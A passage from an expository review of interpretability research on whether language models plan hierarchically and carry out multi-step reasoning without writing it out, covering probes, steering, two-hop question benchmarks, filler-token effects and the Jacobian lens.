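A planned rhyme, like the one that Ma and Rui changed at the line break, is a single target, and the plan ends when the model writes the word. A hierarchical plan has several targets, each with its own series of steps. The fifth condition requires that altering the representation of a subgoal change its steps together. The representation should also stay active until the network reaches the subgoal, and then the next subgoal's representation should replace it. For the traveller, "book the flight" would replace "get the visa" once the visa was obtained.

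### Subgoals that nobody labelled

The most direct evidence in a transformer comes from Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict the moves of agents on a small grid with four walls and eight coloured squares. Each agent had to visit certain colours in a fixed order, and stepping on the wrong colour ended the run. The colours came in four fixed pairs, and each pair was one subgoal. With the colours numbered 0 to 7, the task 0-1-4-5-2-3 has three subgoals: 0-1, 4-5 and 2-3.

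The training data contained only the agents' moves and what was on the grid. It did not state the task, mark where one subgoal ended or include any rewards, so the transformer had to infer an agent's goal from its moves.

Linear probes could nevertheless read the current subgoal from the activations. Their accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle of the network, compared with 25% for guessing among four equally common subgoals. An accuracy of 50% is better than it sounds, because an agent's first moves towards one colour often fit other colours too. As the agent's moves gave more evidence of its goal, the probes assigned more probability to the correct subgoal.

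To test whether such a representation can govern behaviour, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a small controller for each subgoal. A controller is a matrix $U$ that changes the residual stream $e$ at one layer and leaves the transformer's own weights alone:

$$e \leftarrow e + Ue$$

The researchers used the true subgoal labels to train the controllers and to decide which one to apply at each step. When they applied the controllers in the right order, the transformer completed a task with six subgoals, twice as many as in any training task, at a high success rate. The controllers worked best near the middle of the network. Probes could still detect the subgoal in later layers, but by then the network has probably begun to turn it into a particular move.

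### What the second network added

Kobayashi and colleagues then removed the labels. They froze the transformer and added a second network, the metacontroller, which reads the transformer's activations and generates controllers for it. It stores the current controller as a short code $z$, and a gate $\beta$ between 0 and 1 determines how far a newly proposed code $\tilde{z}$ replaces the old one:

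$$z_t = \beta_t\,\tilde{z}_t + (1-\beta_t)\,z_{t-1}$$

The gate keeps the current controller in force at 0 and switches to a new one at 1. During this stage of training, the metacontroller had access to the whole run, including later moves. Its gate came to stay near 0 and jump to about 1 when the agent turned to its next subgoal, even though training did not explicitly penalize frequent switching.

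In the final stage, the researchers replaced the part that could see future steps with one that could not, and trained it with a reward for completing the whole six-subgoal task. The new part learned to complete the task reliably. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which varies single moves, failed because the transformer alone completed the task only about once in a million attempts.

The transformer and the metacontroller therefore both contributed to the hierarchy in this system. The transformer represented the current subgoal and could turn a signal in its middle layers into a series of moves. It apparently acquired both abilities when it learned to predict moves, since training the two networks together usually produced a gate that switched only once, at the start. The metacontroller kept the signal constant and determined when to switch and which subgoal came next.

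The transformer must keep track of subgoals to some extent without the controllers, because it can reproduce the sequences in its training data. But the controllers act on the transformer at every step, so the experiments don't show whether it would keep an altered subgoal and then move to the next one without them. Under the fifth condition, this is good evidence that a subgoal can govern lower-level steps in a transformer, and weaker evidence that the transformer manages a series of subgoals.

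The effect of a single code is also less clear than the success of the full system. In one test, injecting the code for "go to blue" partway through a run raised the rate of reaching the goal from 23% to 36%. The test used a simulated four-legged robot, and the base network was a state-space model, not a transformer.

### Positions in a tree

Prompts can contain hierarchies, such as family trees or nested lists. In *H-Probes* (2026), Dawes, Sharma and colleagues tested whether a model's activations reflect such a hierarchy while the model reasons about it. They gave models binary trees with randomly labelled nodes and asked for the shortest path between two nodes, sometimes through a third. The main trees had only one or two levels below the root (three or seven nodes). They tested open models with up to 14 billion parameters and got the best results from those trained to reason in writing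 before answering.

The researchers recorded the activations at each node in the model's final answer. They then looked for a projection $B$ into at most five dimensions in which the distance between two nodes' activations matches the number of links between them in the tree:

$$\lVert Bx_i - Bx_j \rVert \approx \text{links between } i \text{ and } j$$

A second probe looked for a single direction that encodes a node's depth. Both probes did much better than with shuffled labels, and better still when the model had answered correctly. Without further training, the distance probe also worked well on trees with three or four levels, but the depth probe's correlation with true depth fell to 0.2–0.3.

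To test whether the model depends on this information, Dawes and colleagues removed the dimensions the probes had found from one layer of the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its accuracy on questions it had previously answered correctly fell about as much as when they instead removed the same number of directions in which the activations varied most during the whole reasoning. But they had fitted the probes within the ten directions in which the nodes' activations vary most, so removing the probes' dimensions may well also erase other information, such as which node is which. The drop is therefore only moderate evidence that the model depends on the tree's structure in particular.

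The results also concern a hierarchy of objects, not a hierarchy of goals. A model could represent how objects are nested without dividing its task into subgoals. On a path between two branches, the node where they meet could serve as a subgoal. To test this, researchers could change the model's representation of that node and see whether the model then writes a path through a different node.

The researchers came closer to studying nested steps of reasoning with school-level maths problems. They had a language model judge how the steps in each solution depended on one another, then used probes to look for this structure. In the reasoning model, the correlation was 0.49 for depth and 0.29 for distance. Removing the relevant dimensions lowered its accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for random dimensions. This suggests that the activations carry some information about a step's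 place in the solution, but not that the model chose the step to serve a higher one.

### The next paragraph and the whole document

If a model planned an essay hierarchically, it might have an outline in its activations at the start and a more detailed plan at the start of each paragraph. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) looked for both in Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. They took the activations at the blank line before a paragraph and tried to recover the paragraph's content in two ways. First, they copied the activations into an empty prompt and let the model continue. Second, they trained a linear map from the activations to a numerical summary of the paragraph, then used another network to turn that summary back into text.

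On a measure of similarity in meaning, the copied activations scored 0.43 and the linear map 0.55, compared with 0.82 for the original model with its full context. An empty prompt scored 0.20, and one with the first five tokens of the real paragraph scored 0.50. The activations at the blank line thus reveal about as much as the paragraph's first few words, mostly its subject. The linear map identified at least a related field in 76% of cases, but it matched the paragraph's details with some supporting facts in only 3%, and the copied activations did so in 15%.

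Results were weaker for whole documents. From the activations at the end of the prompt, a similar map recovered a subject that was at least moderately similar for 54% of outlines, but details that matched even minimally for only 24%. The prompts usually included the document's title and a rough list of topics, so part of the match may come from the prompt rather than from a plan the model had made.

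Pochinkov and colleagues also examined when the next topic appears in a model's activations. They asked Gemma 2 9B to write about one subject and then another, and copied activations from tokens around the paragraph break into an empty prompt. Text generated from activations before the break had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second topic, compared with 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. This looks like a switch from one subgoal to the next. However, the prompt named both topics, so the model could have looked up the second one when it reached the break. The researchers call the model "relatively myopic" and leave open how much the information they decoded affects its normal output.

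### Causal tests in large language models

Several experiments from 2026 go further by altering a target or a plan inside a large language model. Some show a target or a phase that affects many tokens, but none shows the model completing one subgoal and moving to the next.

The clearest case is writing to a target length. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, gave Llama-3.1-70B prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". They found three attention heads that compare the current position with the target length. One is most active early in the sentence, one becomes active around the middle and one peaks just before the end, so together they work as a countdown.

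When the researchers patched in the length from a prompt that asked for a shorter sentence, the final word became much more likely at the point where the shorter sentence would end. The same heads also handle lengths that the prompt doesn't state. After two random strings of equal length, the model predicts that a third will be the same length, and patching the closing marks of the first two changes where it predicts the third will end.

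The target length persists over many tokens, and altering it changes the output, which is more than most studies of planning have shown. But it has no subgoals. The sentence experiment also used only pairs of prompts where the model began both sentences with the same words, so it tested when a sentence ends, not whether the model adapts the words between the opening and the end.

A task with a real subgoal gave a less clear result. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through a grid where it had to fetch a key to open a door on the way to the goal. It succeeded in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The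 researchers suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, fetching the key is partly approximated planning, even in the runs where the key is necessary.

They looked for plans in the activations only on grids without keys or doors. A probe predicted the model's next move with 66% accuracy after the model had reasoned in writing and 42% before. The best probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly in only 7% of cases, though chance would give about 0.1%. They also patched in activations from grids where the goal or the agent was in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they patched all layers at once, either at the tokens that describe the grid or at the last token before the move. Patching every layer at the grid tokens is close to giving the model a different grid, so we learn little from it about where a plan might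 be.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) similarly found that a probe could predict how firmly an agent had settled on its next action, but that steering towards a particular action produced it in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering with a random vector. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) uses patching to locate the layers where a model solving a word problem settles which operations it needs. The test checks whether the model is ready to answer or would add more steps, so it concerns the whole plan rather than a single subgoal.

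Ustaomeroglu and Qu had more success with steering in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026). They trained a small network to compress GPT-OSS-20B's middle-layer activations into a summary of 128 numbers and to predict the next summary from it. When they grouped these summaries, they found phases that often lasted for many tokens, such as setting up a maths problem, transforming an expression or checking a result.

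Normally the model added the numbers from 1 to 11 one by one. When the researchers briefly steered it towards a phase for recalling known formulas, it used $n(n+1)/2$ instead. In a broader test, steering the model towards a phase for resolving ambiguity made it do so in 30 of 33 prompts. But steering could not make the model add the numbers from 1 to 61 one by one, so steering may only switch the model between methods it was already reasonably likely to use.

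Changing the phase changed a whole series of lower-level steps, as the fifth condition requires. But "recalling a formula" is an activity, not a state to reach, so it is not clearly a subgoal. The model was also writing its reasoning throughout, so a brief intervention at the start may have directly changed only the first few words, and the model could then have followed the method those words described.

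### Levels in written reasoning

A written solution often has a visible higher level, where the model chooses a strategy, and a lower level, where it carries the strategy out. For example, "let's try a different approach" introduces a new strategy, and the calculations that follow apply it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning improves reasoning largely by improving the higher level.

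They identified planning phrases automatically:

1. They collected all sequences of three to five words from a large set of successful solutions.
2. They grouped sequences with similar meanings.
3. They kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions.

They counted every token in such a phrase as planning and every other token as execution. During training, the models quickly became more confident about execution tokens. In the Qwen models, the variety of planning phrases rose steadily as solutions became longer and more accurate, but in Llama it began to rise only later. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the errors in failed solutions, and planning and strategy errors decreased more than other errors.

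Based on this, they changed the training to give planning tokens 20% more credit in successful solutions and 20% less blame in failed ones. With this change, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 73.1% on the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 68.5% after standard reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B scored slightly lower with the change, 8.3% compared with 8.9%.

These results describe the text and the probabilities of its tokens. A phrase counts as planning because it appears in many solutions, whether or not it affects the steps that follow. Models also learn from human solutions that already have this structure, as Wang and colleagues point out, so a model could learn to write "let's try a different approach" where people tend to write it. The study is therefore evidence of hierarchy in the text, but it doesn't show whether the network computes on two levels.

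*Thought Anchors* (2025) tests whether such sentences govern later ones. The researchers replaced a sentence in a model's reasoning with one that had a different meaning, let the model continue 100 times, and compared the final answers. They also blocked attention to a sentence and measured the effect on each later one. The most influential sentences typically made a plan or went back on an earlier step. Written plans can therefore control many later steps, although this depends partly on the plan staying in the text for the model to read.

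Other researchers build levels of planning into their models. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has them in its architecture, while *HiPER* (2026) trains a language model to write them. At each turn, the model writes whether to switch subgoals, what the current subgoal is and which action to take. It therefore maintains subgoals and later replaces them, but only because the format requires it to write them.

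*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026) finds that even agents trained in this way can drop a subgoal too early or keep it after it stops being useful. Penalising both mistakes during training raised success rates by about 8 to 24 percentage points in two small models.

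## Test scores when models must answer without writing their reasoning

Written subgoals help a model partly because it can read them back. Researchers test how much a model can work out without them by asking it questions, preventing it from writing anything before each answer, and counting how often it is right. These tests don't require access to the model's activations, so researchers can also run them on commercial models.

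Researchers make the model answer at once by switching off its reasoning mode where the developer allows this, telling it to give only the answer, and often showing it solved examples in that format. They may also write the start of the model's reply, usually "Answer:", so the answer has to come next. They then compare the model's score with the score it could get from guessing, memory or a shortcut.

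### One question, two facts

Researchers call a question "two-hop" if answering it requires chaining two facts through a middle term that the question doesn't state. An example is "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" The middle term is 86, Tesla's age at death, and element 86 is radon. If the model must write only "radon", without first writing the age, the layers that look up element 86 must come after the layers that find Tesla's age.

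The model could also write "radon" without ever representing 86. Most people die between 50 and 90, so a model that ignored the name and guessed an element with an atomic number in that range would be right about once in 40 questions of this kind. The training data may have included this exact question and its answer, or texts that mention both Tesla and radon, from which the model learned to associate the two.

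A wrong answer is also ambiguous. If the model has learned the wrong age for Tesla, it will name the wrong element however well it combines facts. Careful studies therefore test each fact separately and repeat the questions with written reasoning to see the best the model can do.

### Removing the shortcuts

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when the United States hosted. But Johansson is American, so many texts mention her together with the United States, and a model can answer correctly from that association alone.

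Yang and colleagues took three precautions:

1. They removed a question if its starting point and its answer appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents. These documents stood in for the models' training data, which most developers don't release.
2. They also asked each model the question without the name, as in "the year the person was born". If the model was right both times, they discarded the question for that model.
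3. They counted only questions for which the model could recall both facts separately.

GPT-4o answered 7.6% of the remaining questions correctly when it had to answer at once and 92.8% when it could reason in writing. On a similar set of questions with only the third precaution in place, scores without written reasoning were on average about three times as high.

GPT-4o's accuracy depended heavily on the type of middle term. It was 5.7% when the middle term was a year and 84.5% when it was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located. About 96% of the 7,232 questions had a year as the middle term, which explains the low overall score. At most 166 had a country, so the 84.5% comes from a small sample.

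For most models, the documents can only approximate the training data. Yang and colleagues therefore also examined OLMo 7B, whose complete training data is public. For 110 questions, the model learned both facts at some point in training, but the starting point and the answer never appeared in the same training sequence. It answered 13 of these questions correctly at some stage, and in 12 of those cases it had learned the separate facts first. So even a fairly small model can combine facts without a shortcut, though it rarely does.

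### Teaching models invented facts

Invented facts rule out memory and shortcuts more firmly, because no existing text contains those facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models, including GPT-4o, facts about fictional couples. One document might say that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training also included two-hop questions with answers about other couples, so the models could practise the format. The test question was "Where was Russ's spouse born?"

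The models could recall the separate facts, and most could combine them well when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to answer without writing it out, they did no better than chance.

The order in which a network stores facts may contribute to these failures, but it probably doesn't fully explain them. If Hay's birthplace is stored in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage, the network finds Hay too late to look up the birthplace. But if facts were spread evenly across the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by luck, so this problem alone could not reduce accuracy to chance. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training only the early layers on marriages and only later layers on birthplaces, but this didn't help.

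The result changed when one of the two facts was real. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model answered about 20% of such questions correctly. It could recall the real fact by itself only about 65% of the time, so it could not be expected to score much above 65%. No text could have linked the fictional person to the answer, so this is strong evidence that the model combined two facts it had learned separately.

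Models also succeeded with two invented facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The same-document result is weaker evidence, because training on both names together could teach the model a direct association between Russ and Showing. When both facts are in the prompt, the model still has to combine them but doesn't have to recall them from its weights.

### How much practice composition needs

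Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one real fact made such a difference. A possible reason is that models learn to combine facts about something only if their training data already combines facts about it. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* by training small language models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 fictional people. Each person had a friend and an enemy, so the researchers could ask questions such as when someone's closest friend was born.

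The researchers divided the people into two groups. The training data gave each fact about everyone by itself, but only for one group did it also include statements that combined two facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about three quarters of that group and tested them on the remaining quarter and on the other group.

With the best mixture of training data, a model with GPT-2's design answered 76% of two-hop questions about the remaining quarter. It answered only about 1% of two-hop questions about people whose facts it had only seen separately, although it answered 82% of single-fact questions about them. When the training data had no combined statements, accuracy was 97% on single-fact questions and near zero on two-hop questions.

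The model learned to answer two-hop questions only when some statements left the friend unnamed, as the test questions did. Statements that gave both the friend's name and birthday did not help by themselves.

Recall may account for much of the 76%, because the model had read combined statements about these people. Karmim and colleagues suggest that it learned associations for particular people rather than a general way to combine facts. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at chance for both groups. Karmim and colleagues also cite Yao and colleagues (2025), who found that the training data a model needs for multi-hop questions grows exponentially with the number of hops.

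These findings seem to conflict with the Scala experiment, in which the fictional person had never appeared in a combined statement. But Scala had probably appeared in many, because ordinary texts often refer to a language indirectly, for example through its creator. In Karmim and colleagues' experiment, nobody in the second group had been the middle term of a combined statement. A model may therefore need practice with the middle term more than with the starting point. This would also fit the high scores for countries, which Yang and colleagues tentatively attribute to how often training texts present facts about countries together or in combination. None of the three studies varied exposure to the middle term separately, so this remains a hypothesis.

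### Higher scores in newer models

Scores on questions about real facts have nevertheless risen. In January 2026, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt reported results on a new set of questions with two to four hops. GPT-4, from 2023, correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 reached 31% and 7%, and Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, reached 60% and 34%. With four hops, every model scored at or near chance.

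Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered a three-hop question that asks when an actor was born. He won the best actor Oscar for a film released in a particular year, which is found by adding Michael Faraday's age at death to 1900. Faraday died at 75, Jack Nicholson won the Oscar for 1975, and Nicholson was born in 1937. Probably no text links Faraday to 1937 in this way.

Greenblatt tried to avoid shortcuts by choosing unrelated facts and ensuring that the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. Unlike Yang and colleagues, Greenblatt did not search training documents. Missing knowledge probably explains few of the failures, at least for Claude Opus 4.5, which recalled 99.7% of the single facts. With written reasoning, it answered 96.8% of all the questions correctly.

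The choice of facts affects the scores a lot. On two-hop questions about better-known facts, Opus 4 scored 52%, up from 31% on the main set, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 53%, down from 60%. Opus 4.5 also did worse than the older Opus 4 on the main set. Comparing Gemini's 60% with the 7.6% that GPT-4o scored on the questions by Yang and colleagues is therefore a poor way to measure progress, because the intermediate answer in those questions was usually a year.

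The Gemini scores are less certain because the model might have reasoned without the software returning the text. Google doesn't let users turn off this model's reasoning, so Greenblatt started the reply for it and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt put the chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the scores at a bit less than 10%, partly because the model failed at four-hop questions, which would have been easy with written reasoning.

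### Competition problems

Competition mathematics problems are closer to a test of planning than two-hop questions, because the model must find the steps itself, while a two-hop question specifies which facts to look up and in what order. But many competition problems are in the training data. On well-known sets, including past AIME problems, Opus 4.5 scored 80% to 90% without written reasoning, and its success was unrelated to difficulty. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, took this as strong evidence of memorisation and therefore assembled 907 mostly easy problems, many of them from middle-school competitions and lesser-known Hungarian contests. On these, Opus 4.5 did worse as the problems got harder, as expected if it was solving them.

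*Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, 2025) compares models by estimating how long people would need to solve the math problems that a model gets right half the time when it answers immediately. In December 2025, the estimate for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 minutes, and the estimate for the best models had been doubling about every nine months.

Two problems rated at three to four minutes illustrate this level. Opus 4.5 correctly answered 105 when asked how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. It answered incorrectly when asked how many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11 (the correct answer is 8). Both prompts repeated the problem five times.

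The main weakness is that nobody timed people solving the problems. Instead, Opus 4.5, using written reasoning, estimated how long a typical AIME participant would need for each one. If every estimate were double the correct time, the true figure would be under two minutes, but the doubling time would stay the same because every model's figure would be off by the same proportion. If Opus 4.5 overestimated mainly the harder problems, the doubling time would be wrong too.

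These figures are a year old. Extrapolating the trend would put the best models at about nine minutes in December 2026. GPT-6 Astra's results on long chains of look-ups suggest that current models can do considerably more without writing out their reasoning than Opus 4.5 could.

### Filler tokens and repeated questions

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) recounts that in 2023 Lanham and colleagues replaced the written reasoning of commercial models with filler tokens (dots) and saw no benefit. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers to use dots on a narrow task, but the training had to include written solutions whose steps could run in parallel.

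Greenblatt found that many newer models benefit from filler text or repetition of the problem without any such training. The prompt either stated the problem once, followed by the numbers from 1 to 300 (1 to 100 for arithmetic), or repeated the problem several times. The table shows the share of correct answers on the competition problems and on generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations.

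| Model | Problems | Problem once | With filler | With repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | competition | 19% | 18% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | arithmetic | 15% | 14% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | competition | 27% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | arithmetic | 25% | 26% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | competition | 45% | 51% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | arithmetic | 47% | 59% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | competition | 46–47% | 53% | 54% |
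| Gemini 3 Pro | arithmetic | 53% | 32% | 68% |

Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, was the first model to gain measurably from filler. Filler also raised the two-hop and three-hop scores. The figures above for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 are with filler. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop questions, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%.

The prompt included a statement that the filler would give the models extra space to process the problem, and this statement alone could have made them more accurate. Greenblatt tested this with Opus 4.5 on the competition problems. The model scored 45.8% with the statement alone, about the same as with neither statement nor filler, and 50.4% with filler alone. Dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well as numbers, so the gain comes from the additional tokens and hardly depends on what they are.

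Gemini 3 Pro's drop from 53% to 32% on arithmetic is the clearest exception. Greenblatt doesn't explain the drop, but it may partly reflect the scoring rather than the model's ability. Gemini's tendency to reason in writing varied with the amount of filler, and any response that contained reasoning counted as wrong. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a similar problem in a different model. When the filler was a list of animals or fruits, that model's accuracy on multiplication fell from 90.6% to nearly zero, and animal names made it write at great length instead of giving a short answer.

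Brauer and colleagues found that filler improved the scores of large open models. DeepSeek V3 rose from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations and from 54% to 72% on questions that add a number to a recalled fact. In Greenblatt's earlier tests, the same model gained only about two percentage points on competition problems and showed no clear gain on arithmetic, so the benefit depends heavily on the task. Filler before the question did not help, which makes sense if the model uses the extra positions to work on the question.

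Repeating the problem may also help because the model can use the whole problem while processing each word of the second copy. In the first copy, it can use only the words up to that point.

It is less obvious why filler helps with two-hop questions, since they require one lookup after another and filler adds no layers. One possibility is that parallel work shortens the chain. While some positions work out Tesla's age, others could look up the elements with atomic numbers in the eighties, and the network would then only have to choose among them. We don't know whether models do anything like this, but this possibility means that a gain from filler doesn't imply a longer series of steps.

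### What accuracy leaves open

A model that finds 86 and then radon gets the same score as one that looks up ten elements in advance and picks one. A model that has only associated Tesla with radon also gets that score on a single question. Removing shortcuts makes the association unlikely but doesn't distinguish between the other two methods.

Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model failed to find the middle term or found it but failed to use it. Scores that accept only exact answers can miss partial success too. When Gemini 3 Pro had to add six recalled numbers, 75% of its answers were within 10 of the correct total, which was usually in the hundreds. Many of these answers would count as errors, even though the model must have recalled and combined most of the numbers at least approximately.

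Even a clean success on a two-hop question is limited evidence of planning, because the question supplies the steps and the model only has to carry them out. Competition problems require more, but many in Greenblatt's set need only basic algebra followed by arithmetic, and Greenblatt could not tell whether filler and repeats help with anything except the arithmetic. A model could therefore recognise a familiar problem type, apply the usual method and gain accuracy only in the calculation, which would be approximated planning with better arithmetic. To distinguish this from deriving the steps, researchers have to look for intermediate results inside the network and change them.

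## What the unwritten steps look like inside the network

If a model answers "radon" to the question about Nikola Tesla's age, the simplest account is that its early layers find 86 and its later layers use 86 to look up the element. Researchers test this account by decoding the activations layer by layer to see whether the middle term, here 86, appears before the answer, and by replacing the middle term to see whether the answer changes to match.

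### Middle term first, answer second

In 2024, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues gave models prompts such as "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and looked inside them for the unstated middle term, Stevie Wonder. According to Brauer and colleagues, the models identified the singer internally, but the evidence for the second step, from the singer to his mother, was weaker.

In the same year, Biran and colleagues traced both steps in *Hopping Too Late*. They found the middle term in early layers and the second lookup in later ones. Wrong answers may occur because the middle term appears too late, leaving too few layers for the second lookup. To test this, they copied activations from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gave the model more layers after it found the middle term. This corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. A shortage of layers can't be the only cause, though,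 because Balesni and colleagues trained the two facts into layers in the right order and the model still failed.

### Answers that appear early

Most of this evidence came from two-hop questions. A three-hop question would be "The author of *Misery* is a citizen of a country on which continent?" The middle terms are Stephen King and the United States, and the answer is North America. If the simple account is right, the network should find King first, then the country, then the continent. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, used questions with up to four hops and found a different order.

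Liu and colleagues examined GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions where the model knew each separate fact and answered the whole question correctly. To decode an activation, they copied it into a placeholder in another prompt. That prompt described Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, and left the model to describe the placeholder in the same way. An entity counted as decodable if it appeared in the text the model generated. The table gives the average first layer, out of 32, at which decoding worked in Llama 3.

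| Question | First middle term, at the end of the subject's name | Answer, at the last token of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Three hops | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Four hops | 5.61 | 4.24 |

With two hops, the middle term appeared at an earlier layer than the answer, as expected, but with four hops the answer appeared first. At the last token alone, the four-hop order was completely reversed, with the answer at layer 4.24, the third middle term at 6.08, the second at 13.18 and the first at 19.43. GPT-J did not show the reversal in the table's comparison. Even with four hops, its first middle term appeared at layer 5.37 on average and its answer at 9.47, though only 42 four-hop questions qualified.

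Liu and colleagues propose that the feed-forward blocks in early layers recall many facts that the context makes likely, including facts needed for later hops, and that attention in deeper layers then extracts the relevant one. In the *Misery* example, the words "on which continent" could lead the early layers to recall North America before the network has identified the author. Liu and colleagues call this early recall an "intuition-like" signal and suggest that shortcuts arise when a model relies on it directly.

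To test whether the signal affects the answer, they replaced single activations with ones from a run with noise added to the subject. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer activations at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the correct answer more than replacing them at the subject. In Llama 3, replacing them at the last few tokens had much less effect than replacing them at the subject. So Llama 3, which showed the clearest reversal, apparently relied less on the early signal. The network may therefore use terms in a different order from the one in which they become readable, and only interventions can show the order of use.

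### The Jacobian lens

A common way to read an activation from the middle of a network is the logit lens, which applies the network's final matrix as if no layers remained. It works well in late layers but poorly in earlier ones, where the network encodes information differently. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens to correct for this difference. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, construct and use it in three steps:

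1. They calculate how a tiny change to the activation at one layer and position would change the final layer's activations at that position and all later ones. The matrix of these effects is the Jacobian.
2. They average the matrices over many positions in 1,000 prompts.
3. To read a new activation, they multiply it by the average matrix and apply the network's usual final step, which gives every token a score.

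$$J_l = \underset{\text{prompts},\; i,\; j \ge i}{\text{average}}\; \frac{\partial x_j^{L}}{\partial x_i^{l}}, \qquad \text{scores}(x_i^{l}) = \text{softmax}\big(U\,\text{norm}(J_l\, x_i^{l})\big)$$

Here $x_i^{l}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ and layer $l$, $L$ is the last layer, and $U$ is the final matrix. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later, on average over many contexts. Averaging matters because in one particular prompt an activation for "spider" might raise only the score of "8", but over many contexts it should mainly make the word "spider" more likely.

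The lens also gives each token a direction in the residual stream, called its J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a large enough combination of these vectors could reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with non-negative weights.

Every activation has a J-space component, which is the closest approximation of this kind, and a remainder, so the J-space is not a separate part of the network. The component never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. It carries meaningful content only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Earlier readouts are mostly noise, and later ones mostly give the next token.

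### Replacing a middle term

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then measured how much of the activation lay along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts at every position and left everything else unchanged. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

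They repeated this with 50 two-hop prompts, each time choosing the replacement at random from the same category as the true middle term. The output that matched the replacement became the model's top answer in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

These results, unlike accuracy alone, suggest that in the successful trials the network used the middle term to look up the second fact. A model that had only associated the question with its answer would not be expected to switch to the number of legs on an ant. The model probably had not looked up several possible answers in advance either, since nothing in the question suggests ants.

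Swapping the middle terms took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers. If the first swap worked because the vector for "spider" already contained some of the vector for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues also derived representations of the middle terms without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same term. They split each representation into its J-space component, which typically accounted for 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder. Across 90 prompts, swapping the J-space component redirected the answer 61% of the time, while swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time. When they held the middle term's J-space content fixed, swapping the remainder redirected the answer only 6% of the time.

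Several lookups can also use the same representation. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" inside the network, the model gave China's capital, language and continent in response to three prompts. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The swap worked least often with number words, so the network may compute with small numbers in a form that the lens doesn't capture.

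### Steps in order, and a planned rhyme

A calculation with two intermediate results shows the order of the steps more clearly. Opus 4.5 correctly answered (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 with 49. The lens showed none of the values 21, 42 and 49 in the first third of the network. All three then rose in the rankings together, but 21 reached the top about 71% of the way through, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching showed that the same depths mattered for the answer.

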